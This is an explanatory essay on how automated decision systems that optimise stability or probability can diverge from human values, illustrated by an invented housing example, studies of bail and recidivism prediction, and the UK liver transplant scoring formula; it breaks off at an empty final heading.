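# When automated decision systems optimise for stability or probability instead of human values

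## What does an automated system do when it optimises a decision?

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make decisions about people or recommend them to an official. Public bodies and companies use them to grade pupils, rank patients and set how long a course of care lasts. Many of these systems optimise, which means their designers choose something measurable and the program looks for the decision that makes it as large or as small as possible. Often they measure how close results stay to the past (stability) or how likely a result is given the data (probability). Programs that generate text choose their words in a related way. The people affected usually care about something else, such as whether a grade is deserved or whether a patient gets better. Research on how large this gap is and what to do about it runs from the first learning machines of the 1950s to current work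 on language models.

### Three flats and six applicants

In an invented example, a housing office has three empty flats and six applicants. A statistical model estimates the chance that each household would still hold its tenancy two years after moving in. A caseworker scores each household's need from 0 to 100. A second model estimates the chance that each household would be stably housed in two years if the office gave it nothing.

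| Applicant | Chance of keeping the tenancy | Need | Chance of a stable home without the flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 20 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.90 | 35 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.85 | 60 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.70 | 55 | 0.15 |
| E | 0.60 | 90 | 0.10 |
| F | 0.50 | 80 | 0.20 |

If the office ranks applicants by their chance of keeping the tenancy, the flats go to A, B and C. The expected number of lasting tenancies is 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 = 2.70, and the tenants' need scores add up to 115. If the office ranks by need, the flats go to E, F and C, who is the only applicant housed under both rankings. The expected number of lasting tenancies falls to 1.95, and the total need score doubles to 230.

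Most of the terms used in optimisation apply to this example. The *decision variable* is what the office can choose. Here it is which three of the six households to house, which gives twenty possible choices. The *objective* is the quantity the office maximises or minimises. On the first list, this is the sum of the predicted chances. A *constraint* is a condition that every permitted decision must meet, whatever its effect on the objective. If the council insists that at least one flat go to a household with a need score of 80 or more, the best permitted choice becomes A, B and E, with 2.45 expected tenancies, and C stays on the waiting list.

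The office presumably wants people who need a home to get one that lasts and does them good. This goal is the *construct*, and no database records it directly. The *target* is the measurable quantity that stands in for the construct, here whether a tenancy is still running after two years. A *proxy objective* is an objective that covers only part of what its designers or the people affected value. The sum of predicted chances is a proxy objective because it leaves out need. *Stakeholders* are all those whose interests the decision affects, whether or not they have a say in it. Here they are the six households, their children, the neighbours, the landlord, and the families who will apply next year.

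### A prediction is not yet a decision

The model estimates that F has a 0.50 chance of keeping the tenancy. The estimate may be accurate, but it doesn't determine what the office should do. An official could treat it as a reason to refuse F, or as a reason to give F the flat and arrange weekly visits from a support worker.

The same goes for the *decision threshold*, the predicted probability above which a system acts. If the office had flats to spare and housed everyone above 0.80, it would house A, B and C. At 0.65 it would also house D. The choice between these thresholds depends on how bad the office considers a failed tenancy compared with turning away a household that would have coped, and the predictions are the same either way.

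The gap is wider when we consider the last column of the table. A has a 0.90 chance of a stable home without any help, so the flat adds 0.05. It adds 0.55 for D, 0.50 for E and 0.45 for C. An office that wanted its flats to make the most difference would house those three and expect 1.50 more stable households than if it had done nothing. Choosing A, B and C adds only 0.60, although the office's record of kept tenancies will look better.

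*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) draws this distinction between ranking people by predicted risk and ranking them by the expected effect of help. According to the paper, prediction alone can be enough if the institution knows its field well enough to fill in the costs and benefits of each alternative. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) proves, in a simplified mathematical model with yes-or-no variables, that the best measurement for predicting an outcome is almost never the best one for improving it. How often this holds outside the model has to be tested empirically. Offices fall back on plain prediction partly because the last column is much harder to estimate than the first. Once A has moved into the flat, nobody can observe what would have happened to A without it.

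### Stability and probability as objectives

A *stability objective* rewards keeping a quantity, a distribution or a state of the world close to a reference, which is usually the past. The system chooses x to make the distance |x − r| small, where r is the reference. An aircraft's automatic pilot does this with the preset course as r. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes a passage in which Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes this as a perfectly appropriate task for a machine. The housing office would have a stability objective if it tried to keep each district's share of the flats as close as possible to last year's.

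A *probability-based decision* treats a person or case according to the likely outcome, estimated from data on similar cases. The office's first list does this, and so does an email filter when it moves a message to the junk folder because most messages like it were junk.

Neither of these is a value in itself. An autopilot will hold a course towards a mountain as accurately as one towards an airport, so its accuracy is useful only if somebody chose the course well. Staying close to past results can make a rule predictable, which helps tenants and landlords plan. It can also make comparisons fair when a points score or an exam grade is supposed to mean the same from one year to the next. But if last year's allocation excluded a district for bad reasons, a system with this objective will exclude it again, and its measure of success will count that as a good result.

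Probability also gives no reason, on its own, to choose one decision over another. It summarises how often something happened in cases that somebody decided to count as similar. A hospital that gives a scarce treatment to the patients most likely to survive with it may save more lives than one that draws lots, and saving those lives is the reason to rank patients that way. So even where a statistical rule forecasts better than an experienced official, someone still has to decide what purpose the forecast should serve.

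### Where designers make value choices

The word "optimise" makes this process sound more settled than it is. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) find choices about values in each of four stages of optimisation: modelling, measurement, computing and application.

In modelling, designers write down the objective, the decision variable and the constraints. If the housing office wants both lasting tenancies and need to count, it has to combine them into one number, say w × (chance of keeping the tenancy) + (1 − w) × (need ÷ 100), and somebody has to choose the weight w. With the same facts about every applicant, the flats go to C, E and F at w = 0.5, to B, C and E at 0.6, and to A, B and C at 0.7. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue that no single number of this kind can be neutral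 or sufficient where people differ in their values and in how they act on them. They concede that one may be enough for simple jobs, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's. Housing is clearly not so simple, though their argument leaves open how much harm a single score causes in any given case.

The choice of decision variable also depends on assumptions. The office's model takes the three flats as given and selects who should get them. The calculation leaves out whether the council should have built ten and who put this office in charge. Laufer and colleagues also point out that the objective tends to depend on who takes part in choosing it. In their toy example, a company board without union representatives puts the company's earnings into dividends, while a board that includes them spends more on pay.

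Values can also drop out altogether. A shirt maker that minimises the cost of its textiles may end up buying from a factory with dangerous working conditions. Its analysts may never have thought about the factory, or they may have known and kept quiet. An outsider who reads only the mathematics can't tell which, because the model looks identical in both cases. (Designers can write a value they do remember either as a constraint or as part of the objective, and the results may differ a good deal.)

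In the measurement stage, designers decide what to record and how. A transport planner may represent a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level, and the office describes households in similarly little detail. These choices are partly a matter of convenience. The data scientists in *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) relied heavily on predictive performance when judging how to formulate a problem, which favours targets that are easy to predict.

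Measurement error does more harm in an optimisation than one might expect. Laufer and colleagues recount that when investors tried Harry Markowitz's method for finding the best mix of assets, it did worse than splitting the money equally. The method invested heavily in the assets with the highest expected returns, which tended to be the ones whose returns analysts had measured worst. A housing office that picks the top three households from a noisy list runs the same risk, since a household can reach the top because the model scored it too high.

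Even the computing stage, which looks purely technical, can affect who gets a home. A program can check all twenty possible choices in the example, but a city with thousands of flats and rules about family size and school places may be unable to check every option. Its programmers can solve an easier version of the problem with some conditions loosened (a *relaxation*), or use a method that only guarantees a result within some factor of the best (an *approximation algorithm*). Suppose the method guarantees at least 90 per cent of the best total for the six applicants. The best total is 2.70, so any choice that totals 2.43 or more is acceptable, and five of the twenty qualify. Their need scores range from 110 to 150, and only one of the five houses E. Whether E gets a home could then depend on the order in which the software searches. An office that reports the result as "optimal" without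 mentioning the guarantee hides this from everyone, and may not realise it itself.

Application is the step from "this is the solution" to "this is what we should do". Laufer and colleagues argue that the first does not justify the second. If "maximise" is replaced with "minimise", the same procedure returns the worst choice, which is again optimal for the problem as written. More generally, someone can make any decision come out as optimal by narrowing the permitted choices enough and wording the objective suitably. A manager who had already promised the flats to A, B and D could find a formula that selects them. An applicant therefore learns nothing from the word "optimal" until the office explains what it maximised, over which choices, and why that was the right thing to maximise.

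If the office trains next year's model only on the households it housed this year, the model will learn a lot about people like A and nothing about people like F.

None of this shows that optimisation is a bad way to decide, and Laufer and colleagues don't claim that it does. An official who reviews the files by hand also weighs need against reliability, and may never tell anyone how much weight each gets. People can at least dispute a written objective, provided they get to see it.

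### Wiener, Weizenbaum and an early reply

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that a machine can achieve the goal it was given and still harm the people who set it. Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who had written *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines, described checkers-playing machines that could learn to beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He imagined a factory owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Similarly, a machine that learned strategy from a war game might win on points at the cost of the country's survival if the rules for victory differed from what the country wanted. Wiener concluded that if people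 can't intervene once the machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener's warning has two parts, a wrong purpose and the inability to interrupt in time. His point about interruption was largely about information, since people who don't know that something is going wrong have no reason to stop it. The second part can therefore apply even to a housing office, which works over weeks and can always stop. If the office counts only kept tenancies, it hears very little from the households it refused and may not know that anything is wrong.

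In 1966 Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's sentences back into questions, and he was alarmed by how readily people confided in it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he denied that a computer's decision should be called judgement. In passages quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), he argued that a decision reached by logic alone is "a determined calculation" with only one possible outcome, and that the limits on what computers should do are a matter of "oughts", whatever the machines turn out to be capable of. He had also complained, in a 1972 remark reproduced in Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023), that no human is responsible any longer for "what the machine says", so nobody has a basis on which to challenge it.

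The philosopher James Moor argued in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that we should find out by testing whether a computer is competent at a task. Weizenbaum had written that computers might reach correct decisions, but always on bases that no human being should accept. Moor replied that Weizenbaum had not shown this. A doctor from outside a community may treat its members better than anyone inside it. MYCIN, a program of the time that recommended drugs for bacterial infections, gave explanations that a physician could check, and in a preliminary evaluation experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases. Moor did set one limit, which was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or the priorities among them.

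Moor seems right about competence, but his test needs a standard to judge decisions against. He distinguished decisions under clear standards, such as a bet on a horse, from decisions under fuzzy ones, such as the choice of a career, where there is no agreed list of correct answers and the reasons someone gives matter more. Who ought to get a flat is a fuzzy question. The office instead adopts a clear one as its target, whether a tenancy lasted two years, and so obtains a record it can check. That record may be excellent, but it covers something narrower than the decision the office had to make.

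The line he draws around basic goals is also harder to maintain than it looks. No housing office would ask a computer how much an urgent need should count against a lasting tenancy. But an analyst might well set w at 0.7 because the tenancy data are complete and the need scores are patchy, and E would then lose the flat to A.

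## Do statistical rules decide better than people?

Moor wanted tests to settle whether a computer is competent at a task. When he wrote, psychologists had been running such tests for decades, mostly on forecasts, and formulas had usually matched or beaten the professionals. This is a strong argument for automating decisions that depend on a forecast, but its strength varies with how much else the decision involves and how good the best available forecast is.

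### Clinicians and formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast. In the clinical method, a professional studies the file, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and forms an impression. In the statistical or mechanical method, an equation or a fixed table combines the facts, so the same facts always give the same forecast. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two methods on questions such as who would do well in training and which prisoners would break parole. The statistical method did at least as well in all but one.

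Later reviews drew on far more evidence and reached much the same conclusion. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl counted 136 studies and found the mechanical method almost always equal or superior. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues found it about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent, and the two performed about equally in the rest. Experience didn't close the gap, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview data.

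A tie is still good news for the formula, since it costs almost nothing to run and a psychologist's afternoon doesn't.

The most likely explanation is that people are good at gathering information about a case but less good at combining it. A caseworker in the invented housing office may notice things about household E that no form asks for. But she then has to weigh them against income, health and family size, and do so in the same way for every household. Her judgement may shift because she is tired, or because the previous applicant was so desperate that this one looks comfortable by comparison. An equation applies the same weights every time. It can also take her impressions as inputs, as the office's formula does with the need score. The research therefore supports using a formula to combine the information, but not removing people from the process altogether.

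To compare how well professionals and statistical rules predict, researchers need a recorded outcome, such as a grade, a diagnosis or a new arrest, and they score both on it. This is fair if the professional was only trying to predict that outcome, but less fair if she also had other aims.

### The New York bail study

Bail hearings are close to a pure prediction problem. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and is supposed to base that decision on what the defendant would do if released. In New York City, the law required judges to consider the risk that the defendant would not return to court.

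Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on bail cases heard in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The model used gradient boosted decision trees, a method that adds together many small flowcharts, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. It used only information that the judge also had at the hearing. Judges released almost half of the defendants who were in the riskiest 1 per cent by the model's estimate, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court.

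It is harder to show that the model would have decided better. Court records show whether a released defendant came back to court, but nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done. A model's recommendation to release someone the judge jailed therefore can't be checked against the facts. This *selective labels* problem affects any system that learns from past decisions, including the housing office's.

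Kleinberg and colleagues got round part of the problem by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges see similar defendants. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 defendants out of 100 and a stricter judge 80. Among the lenient judge's 90, the researchers can treat the ten whom the model rates riskiest as if they had been jailed. The records show how the other 80 behaved, because the lenient judge released them. If fewer of them missed court than of the stricter judge's 80, the model was better than the stricter judge at choosing whom to jail.

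This method can test a rule that jails more people than the lenient judges did, but not one that frees people whom the judges jailed. To test the second kind, the researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, using the outcomes of released defendants who looked similar on paper. These estimates could make the model look better than it was if judges had jailed people for good reasons missing from the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation assuming that jailed defendants were worse risks than they looked on paper.

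In the simulations, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing any more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. ("Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, the outcome judges were meant to consider under New York law.) A city could not have both gains in full, and the figures come from a simulation rather than from a court that tried the rule. But even half the gain would be very large. Where judges jail 1,000 people, a 41.9 per cent cut would mean jailing as few as 581. The other 419 would be spared weeks or months in a cell that bring no benefit to public safety and happen only because judges are worse than a computer program at ranking risks. Anyone who wants judges to keep the decision for the sake of human values has to justify jailing those 419 people.

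### Omitted-payoff bias

Perhaps the judges were not making mistakes, because they were also trying to achieve something else. A rule can look better than human decision-makers because the comparison measures both against only some of the aims that the humans pursue, a problem Kleinberg and colleagues call *omitted-payoff bias*.

In the housing office example, a caseworker who ranks applicants by need scores 28 per cent lower than the software on lasting tenancies, but her tenants have twice the total need of the software's, which was her aim. Her lower score reflects that aim and doesn't show whether she can predict which tenancies will last. A consultant who measured only lasting tenancies could still write a persuasive report recommending her replacement.

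A judge may release a risky defendant who looks after small children, or jail a fairly safe one because the charge is serious and the victim lives next door. Judges may also worry about how many Black and Hispanic defendants end up in jail, or worry more about violence than about missed court dates. A model that predicts only failure to appear could do better than judges on that measure while making outcomes worse on all the others.

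Kleinberg and colleagues tested for some of this. They found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and found that the rule could keep its gains while reducing racial disparities in the jailed population. So neither an aversion to violence nor a wish to jail fewer people from minorities can explain why the judges did worse, since the model could have served both aims better than they did.

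This is good evidence on the aims that the researchers could measure. It doesn't cover cases like the mother whose children would go into care, because an arrest record doesn't show why her judge released her. Reasons like hers could explain the whole gap only if they were common and weighty, and favoured the defendants whom the model rates as most likely to abscond. That seems unlikely, though they may well explain part of it. A hidden aim also may not deserve any credit. If a judge jails people to punish them before trial, he is pursuing a "payoff" that the model omits, but the law gives him no right to pursue it.

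The economist Ashesh Rambachan asked whether accurate predictions combined with any of a wide range of preferences could explain a judge's decisions, which avoids having to choose one objective and score judges on it. If no such combination can, the judge must be getting the risks wrong. He estimates that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes that hidden aims can't explain, as Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports. Because that figure is a minimum, other judges may make them too. The test still needs an assumption about which characteristics of a defendant a judge might care about for their own sake.

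### Judges who overrule the score

Courts rarely leave the decision entirely to a model. More often, the judge sees a risk score with a recommendation and may depart from it. The best argument for allowing this goes back to Meehl, who imagined a generally accurate formula that predicts a certain professor will go to the cinema this week. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. How far this example supports overruling formulas in practice depends on how often the people who do so have such decisive information.

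*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies this question in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the United States to introduce a risk score for bail. Judges there may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. If judges follow the law, omitted payoffs (goals they have that the score leaves out) are less of a worry than usual.

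A judge might overrule the score just because she wants to release more people than it recommends, which is a difference in policy, not skill. So the researchers compared each judge with how the algorithm would have done at that judge's own release rate. The two misconduct rates will be the same if she differs from the algorithm only in leniency, and hers will be lower if she has noticed something useful. The missing outcomes are a problem here too, so the researchers estimated them by extrapolating from the differences between judges who had received similar cases.

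On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent of the mean rate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

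The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They are about as strict as their colleagues and have similar politics and years of experience, although far fewer of them used to work in law enforcement. They overrule the score about as often as the others do, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to do better because of how they use information that the algorithm doesn't have.

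In a survey, the better judges put more weight on a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. Court records fit this account, since the better judges more often ordered treatment or counselling as a condition of release, while the weaker ones tended to set money bail. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to details that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After a defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants who had no connection to that case.

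Angelova and colleagues describe their evidence on these causes as suggestive, which seems right, since judges may not know or admit what influences them. The main result is more solid, and it doesn't fully support either side of the argument. Automating every release decision in that city would reduce misconduct, but the city would lose the knowledge of its best judges. A court couldn't easily keep just those judges either, because identifying them takes a great many cases and some difficult statistics.

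### How predictable are people?

A formula can beat professionals and still be inaccurate if the professionals are inaccurate too. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, with people recruited online. The recruits read short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, which gave each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record, and guessed who would offend again within two years. Individual recruits were right about 62 per cent of the time, and COMPAS was right 65 per cent of the time. When twenty recruits voted on each defendant, the majority was right 67 per cent of the time. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

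The formula with two inputs is also an algorithm, and a cheap one that anybody can check by hand, so the result is not the defeat for algorithms that many readers took it to be. It does count against buying a complicated secret score when a simple public one is good enough.

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. This was partly because Dressel and Farid had told participants after every answer whether it was correct, which let them learn. When Lin and colleagues withheld this feedback, people fell further behind. Algorithms also did better than people when both had more information, which fits the older finding that people struggle to combine a lot of it. Real judges get long files and little feedback, so they work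 in conditions like those in which people did badly.

An accuracy of 65 per cent is still not good. A little under half of the Florida defendants offended again, so someone who predicted "no" every time would have been right in more than half of cases.

In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues report on the Fragile Families Challenge, a direct attempt to find the limit of how accurately life outcomes can be predicted. The challenge used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth, with nearly 13,000 variables recorded up to the age of nine. The organisers asked researchers to predict six outcomes for the family when the child was fifteen, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. They held back some of the answers, and 160 teams submitted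 valid predictions, many of them made with machine learning.

The organisers scored the entries by R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect model. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, including eviction. The typical error is proportional to the square root of 1 − R², so the best entries' errors were about 11 per cent smaller than those from guessing the average for grades and hardship, and less than 3 per cent smaller for the other outcomes. The winning models were only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables.

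Six years is a long time in a child's life, and 4,000 families is a small sample for machine learning, so a model with more data and a shorter horizon could do better. Still, the challenge is a warning to anyone who assumes that a thick file makes a person predictable. The invented housing model gave its applicants chances between 0.50 and 0.95. A real office might find that an honest model put nearly everyone close to the average, and then a ranking by predicted success would decide very little on the merits. (Whether it is fair to judge individuals by such a ranking at all is a separate objection, and better accuracy wouldn't remove it.)

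These findings are compatible with the gains in the bail study. A court that must jail some defendants benefits from ranking them slightly better, even if many of the individual predictions are wrong. The same accuracy may be far too low for an agency deciding whether to intervene in a single family. How accurate a prediction needs to be depends on how the institution will use it and how it would otherwise have decided.

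### Language models against professionals

All these comparisons used models built for one purpose, with a fixed list of inputs. Language models can read the whole file, including a doctor's notes or a lawyer's argument, which used to be the professional's advantage.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a test in which the doctor or the model had to ask questions and order examinations before naming a disease. A program that made OpenAI's o3 model work like a panel of physicians diagnosed 80 per cent of the cases correctly. Twenty-one practising physicians averaged 20 per cent and spent more on tests. But the physicians weren't allowed to look anything up or consult a colleague, and journals publish such cases because they are unusual. The result is weak evidence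 about ordinary patients, such as those with a cough, for whom the correct decision is often to do nothing.

In *Judge AI* (2025), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in an invented war crimes case. Earlier researchers had given the same case to 31 American federal judges, varying whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent favoured him. Sympathy influenced the judges, while precedent had little effect. The reverse was true of GPT-4o, and Posner and Saran could not get it to behave like the judges by changing its instructions.

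Both models are now out of date, and newer ones would probably do better on the medical cases, where a pathologist can confirm the diagnosis. It is much less clear what "better" would mean for the war crimes appeal, which has no answer that anyone can confirm. People will prefer the machine if they think judges should apply precedent strictly, and the judges if they think mercy is part of the job.

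## How does a value get lost on the way to a measurable target?

Survival seems like a safe basis for a score because doctors can confirm when someone died. In March 2018, the United Kingdom began offering most livers from brain-dead donors according to a formula that predicts how much longer each patient would live with a transplant than without one. The formula tends to rank patients in their twenties and thirties below equally ill patients in their sixties, even though the younger patients have the most years to gain.

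Nobody seems to have intended this. The designers cared about years of life, but they could measure only survival over the next five years. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues call such a gap a *target-construct mismatch*, meaning that the system predicts something other than what its designers want to know.

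### The Transplant Benefit Score

According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, the local transplant centre used to get the first offer of a liver and give it to its sickest patient of a suitable blood group and size. Now there is one national list, and livers are generally offered first to a named patient. The score doesn't cover patients who will die very soon without a transplant, who come before everyone else. Centres also still choose who gets a liver from a donor whose heart has stopped.

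NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the purpose of the change as more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. This is the construct. The target is the Transplant Benefit Score, which a program works out for each patient whenever a liver becomes available:

score = (expected days alive in the next five years with this liver) − (expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant)

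The program uses 21 facts about the patient, such as age and diagnosis, and seven about the donor. It caps both survival terms at five years, or 1,826 days, so a patient who would live five years and a day with the new liver counts the same as one who would live another forty.

A methods paper from NHS Blood and Transplant, dated November 2021, describes how its statisticians estimated the two terms. They estimated survival after a transplant from the records of 3,484 operations between 2006 and 2012. Survival without one is harder to estimate, because within two years most people on the list have received a liver, died or left the list for another reason. Those who received livers also tended to be the sickest. Simply dropping them from the data on the day of surgery would have made life without a transplant look safer than it is. The statisticians corrected for this by giving extra weight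 to the remaining patients who resembled those who had left. The bail study had to deal with the same selective labels problem.

The five-year limit comes from these records too. The statisticians extracted the transplant data in July 2014, so even the patients from 2006 had less than nine years of follow-up, and those from 2012 had about two. Narayanan and colleagues quote a statement in which the developers say they chose five years because "data were readily available" for that period and not for a longer one.

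A patient group objected to the cap through official channels in 2015, three years before the scheme began, but the cap stayed. The group told the developers that the cap would underestimate what younger patients gain, because it counts only five years of that gain. It added that a long wait does particular damage to people trying to start a career or a family.

### What the cap does to the ranking

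In 2024 a modelling study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* worked out how the score treats patients of different ages. It used the records of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease from the Edinburgh transplant unit who were ill enough for the waiting list, together with synthetic data made to resemble real patients. These are the medians:

| | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
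| Predicted days alive without one | 263 | 861 |
| Difference | 1,336 | 712 |
| Reported median score | 1,317 | 706 |

(The last two rows differ slightly because the median of a set of differences is not the same as the difference between two medians.)

The older patients score almost twice as high. The two groups differ by only 26 days in the first row and by 598 days in the second. About 96 per cent of the gap between them comes from how soon they would die without a transplant, and almost none from how long they would live after one. Most people survive five years with a new liver, so the cap makes nearly everyone's prospects after surgery look alike. Narayanan and colleagues find this ironic, because predicting survival after surgery was supposed to be the new score's main advantage over the old rule.

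The age groups were equally ill by the usual measures, with a median score of 56 on UKELD, a British formula that uses blood tests to grade the severity of liver failure. A patient needs 49 to join the waiting list. According to the study, some older patients could score high enough to expect a liver while their UKELD was still below 49, but many younger patients would need a UKELD above 60.

Suppose we somehow knew the lifespans of two invented patients. The older one will live 9 months without a transplant and 12 years with one. The younger one will live 3 years without and 30 years with. The benefit that a score assigns to each of them depends on where it stops counting:

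| Limit | Older patient's gain | Younger patient's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.25 years | 2 years |
| 10 years | 9.25 years | 7 years |
| 20 years | 11.25 years | 17 years |
| None | 11.25 years | 27 years |

With no limit, the younger patient gains more than twice as much, but she comes second under the five-year rule. She moves ahead only when the limit exceeds 14 years and 3 months, so collecting a few more years of data might not change the order.

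One argument for still treating the older patient first is that the younger patient, who can wait three years, may get a later liver. The table leaves this out because it compares a transplant today with no transplant ever. If a second liver arrives after more than nine months but within three years, giving the first to the older patient saves both, while giving it to the younger patient means the older one dies before the second arrives. The argument works only if the younger patient's turn comes, and on a national list new urgent patients keep joining ahead of her.

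Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant's figures for the scheme's first full year look less extreme. They show that 51 per cent of patients aged 17 to 29 received a liver, compared with 39 per cent of those in their thirties, 38 per cent in their forties and 55 per cent in their sixties. But these livers didn't all go to the patient with the top score, so the figures can't show how young adults would do if the score alone decided who received a liver.

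The same newspaper investigation, which Narayanan and colleagues recount, described Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. She found out by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver. Her doctors knew little about the score, and the health service repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it. No doctor could override the result, and she had no right of appeal. She eventually worked out how age affected the score by using a web app that the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team had built to calculate it for any patient.

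Waiting also does harm that survival figures don't measure. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient groups, one patient describes waiting more than three years and being too ill by the second year to do anything but nap on the sofa. The groups want quality of life to count in the score. More years of data wouldn't help, because quality of life was also left out of the scheme's stated aims, before anyone chose a target.

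### Cancer patients and the 2022 revision

The score also worked badly for patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. For the first three years, they rarely received a liver through it. In 2018–19 they made up 21 per cent of the waiting list but received 12 per cent of the transplants, including some through other routes.

Critics of the score eventually showed that its formula predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with cancer than for the same patient without it. The developers had built separate models for the two groups from separate sets of records, and the cancer set was small. Each model starts from a curve of survival over time for a standard patient and adjusts it for everyone else. The curves varied greatly with the year patients joined the list, and the developers had assigned all new patients to the earliest year.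 The list of factors and their weights shows none of this, so finding the fault requires comparing predictions for the same patient with and without cancer.

Before revising the score, NHS Blood and Transplant ran simulations that showed how much this choice of year mattered. With the same updated data, cancer patients ranked first for 3 per cent of livers if the standard patient had joined in the earliest year, and for 21 per cent if the standard patient had joined in the latest.

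The working group tried fourteen versions. It rejected four because they gave cancer patients too little priority and two because they gave them too much. By the group's own estimates, the four that gave too little priority produced the most years of life. The version it recommended produced 3,886 patient-years, about 5 per cent fewer than the existing score's 4,086, with practically the same number of deaths. The group accepted a lower total to give cancer patients a share it considered reasonable.

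The group also replaced the unreliable curves with ones based on published survival studies, which its clinicians found more plausible. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score on 4 October 2022.

The cap remained, and the revision probably made it harder for younger patients to get a liver. People with liver cancer are older than others on the list. Compared with actual allocations, the recommended version reduced the number of livers going to patients aged 17 to 49 from 156 to 131 and raised the number going to people in their sixties from 208 to 240. The working group acknowledged that more livers would go to older patients and attributed this to treating cancer patients more fairly.

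### What the score achieved

Allen, Taylor and colleagues evaluated the scheme's first two years in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients lived longer from the day they joined the list, and survival after surgery was no worse. Death rates also became more even across age groups. Any proposal to shift livers back to younger patients has to address what should happen to the older patients who might then die waiting.

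It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the score. The country introduced it on the same day that it moved from regional to national lists, and that move alone would help very ill patients in places with few donors. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the move, along with a better assessment of need, explains the fall in deaths. But in simulations by Allen and colleagues, the full score did better than rules based only on survival without a transplant or only on survival after one. However, if simulations estimate years of life with models that stop at five years, they can't measure the later years that the cap leaves out.

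Clinicians also defended the score in letters to *The Lancet*, which a reader summarises in a comment under the article by Narayanan and colleagues. According to that comment, Raj and colleagues answered that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back. Qu and Schmelzle reportedly added that MELD, the severity score used in much of Europe, has its own problems with cancer patients. The point made by Raj and colleagues is a good medical reason for some young cancer patients to wait, but it doesn't explain the age gap in the Edinburgh data, which concern patients with chronic liver disease.

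The same reader noted that the old rule was statistical as well. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes how UKELD was derived from data on how long patients on the British waiting list survived. Someone who objects to ranking patients by formula has to object to the old rule too. The more important differences are that the old formula estimated only the risk of dying soon, and that a doctor at the transplant centre still chose the patient.

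### Plans for a new score

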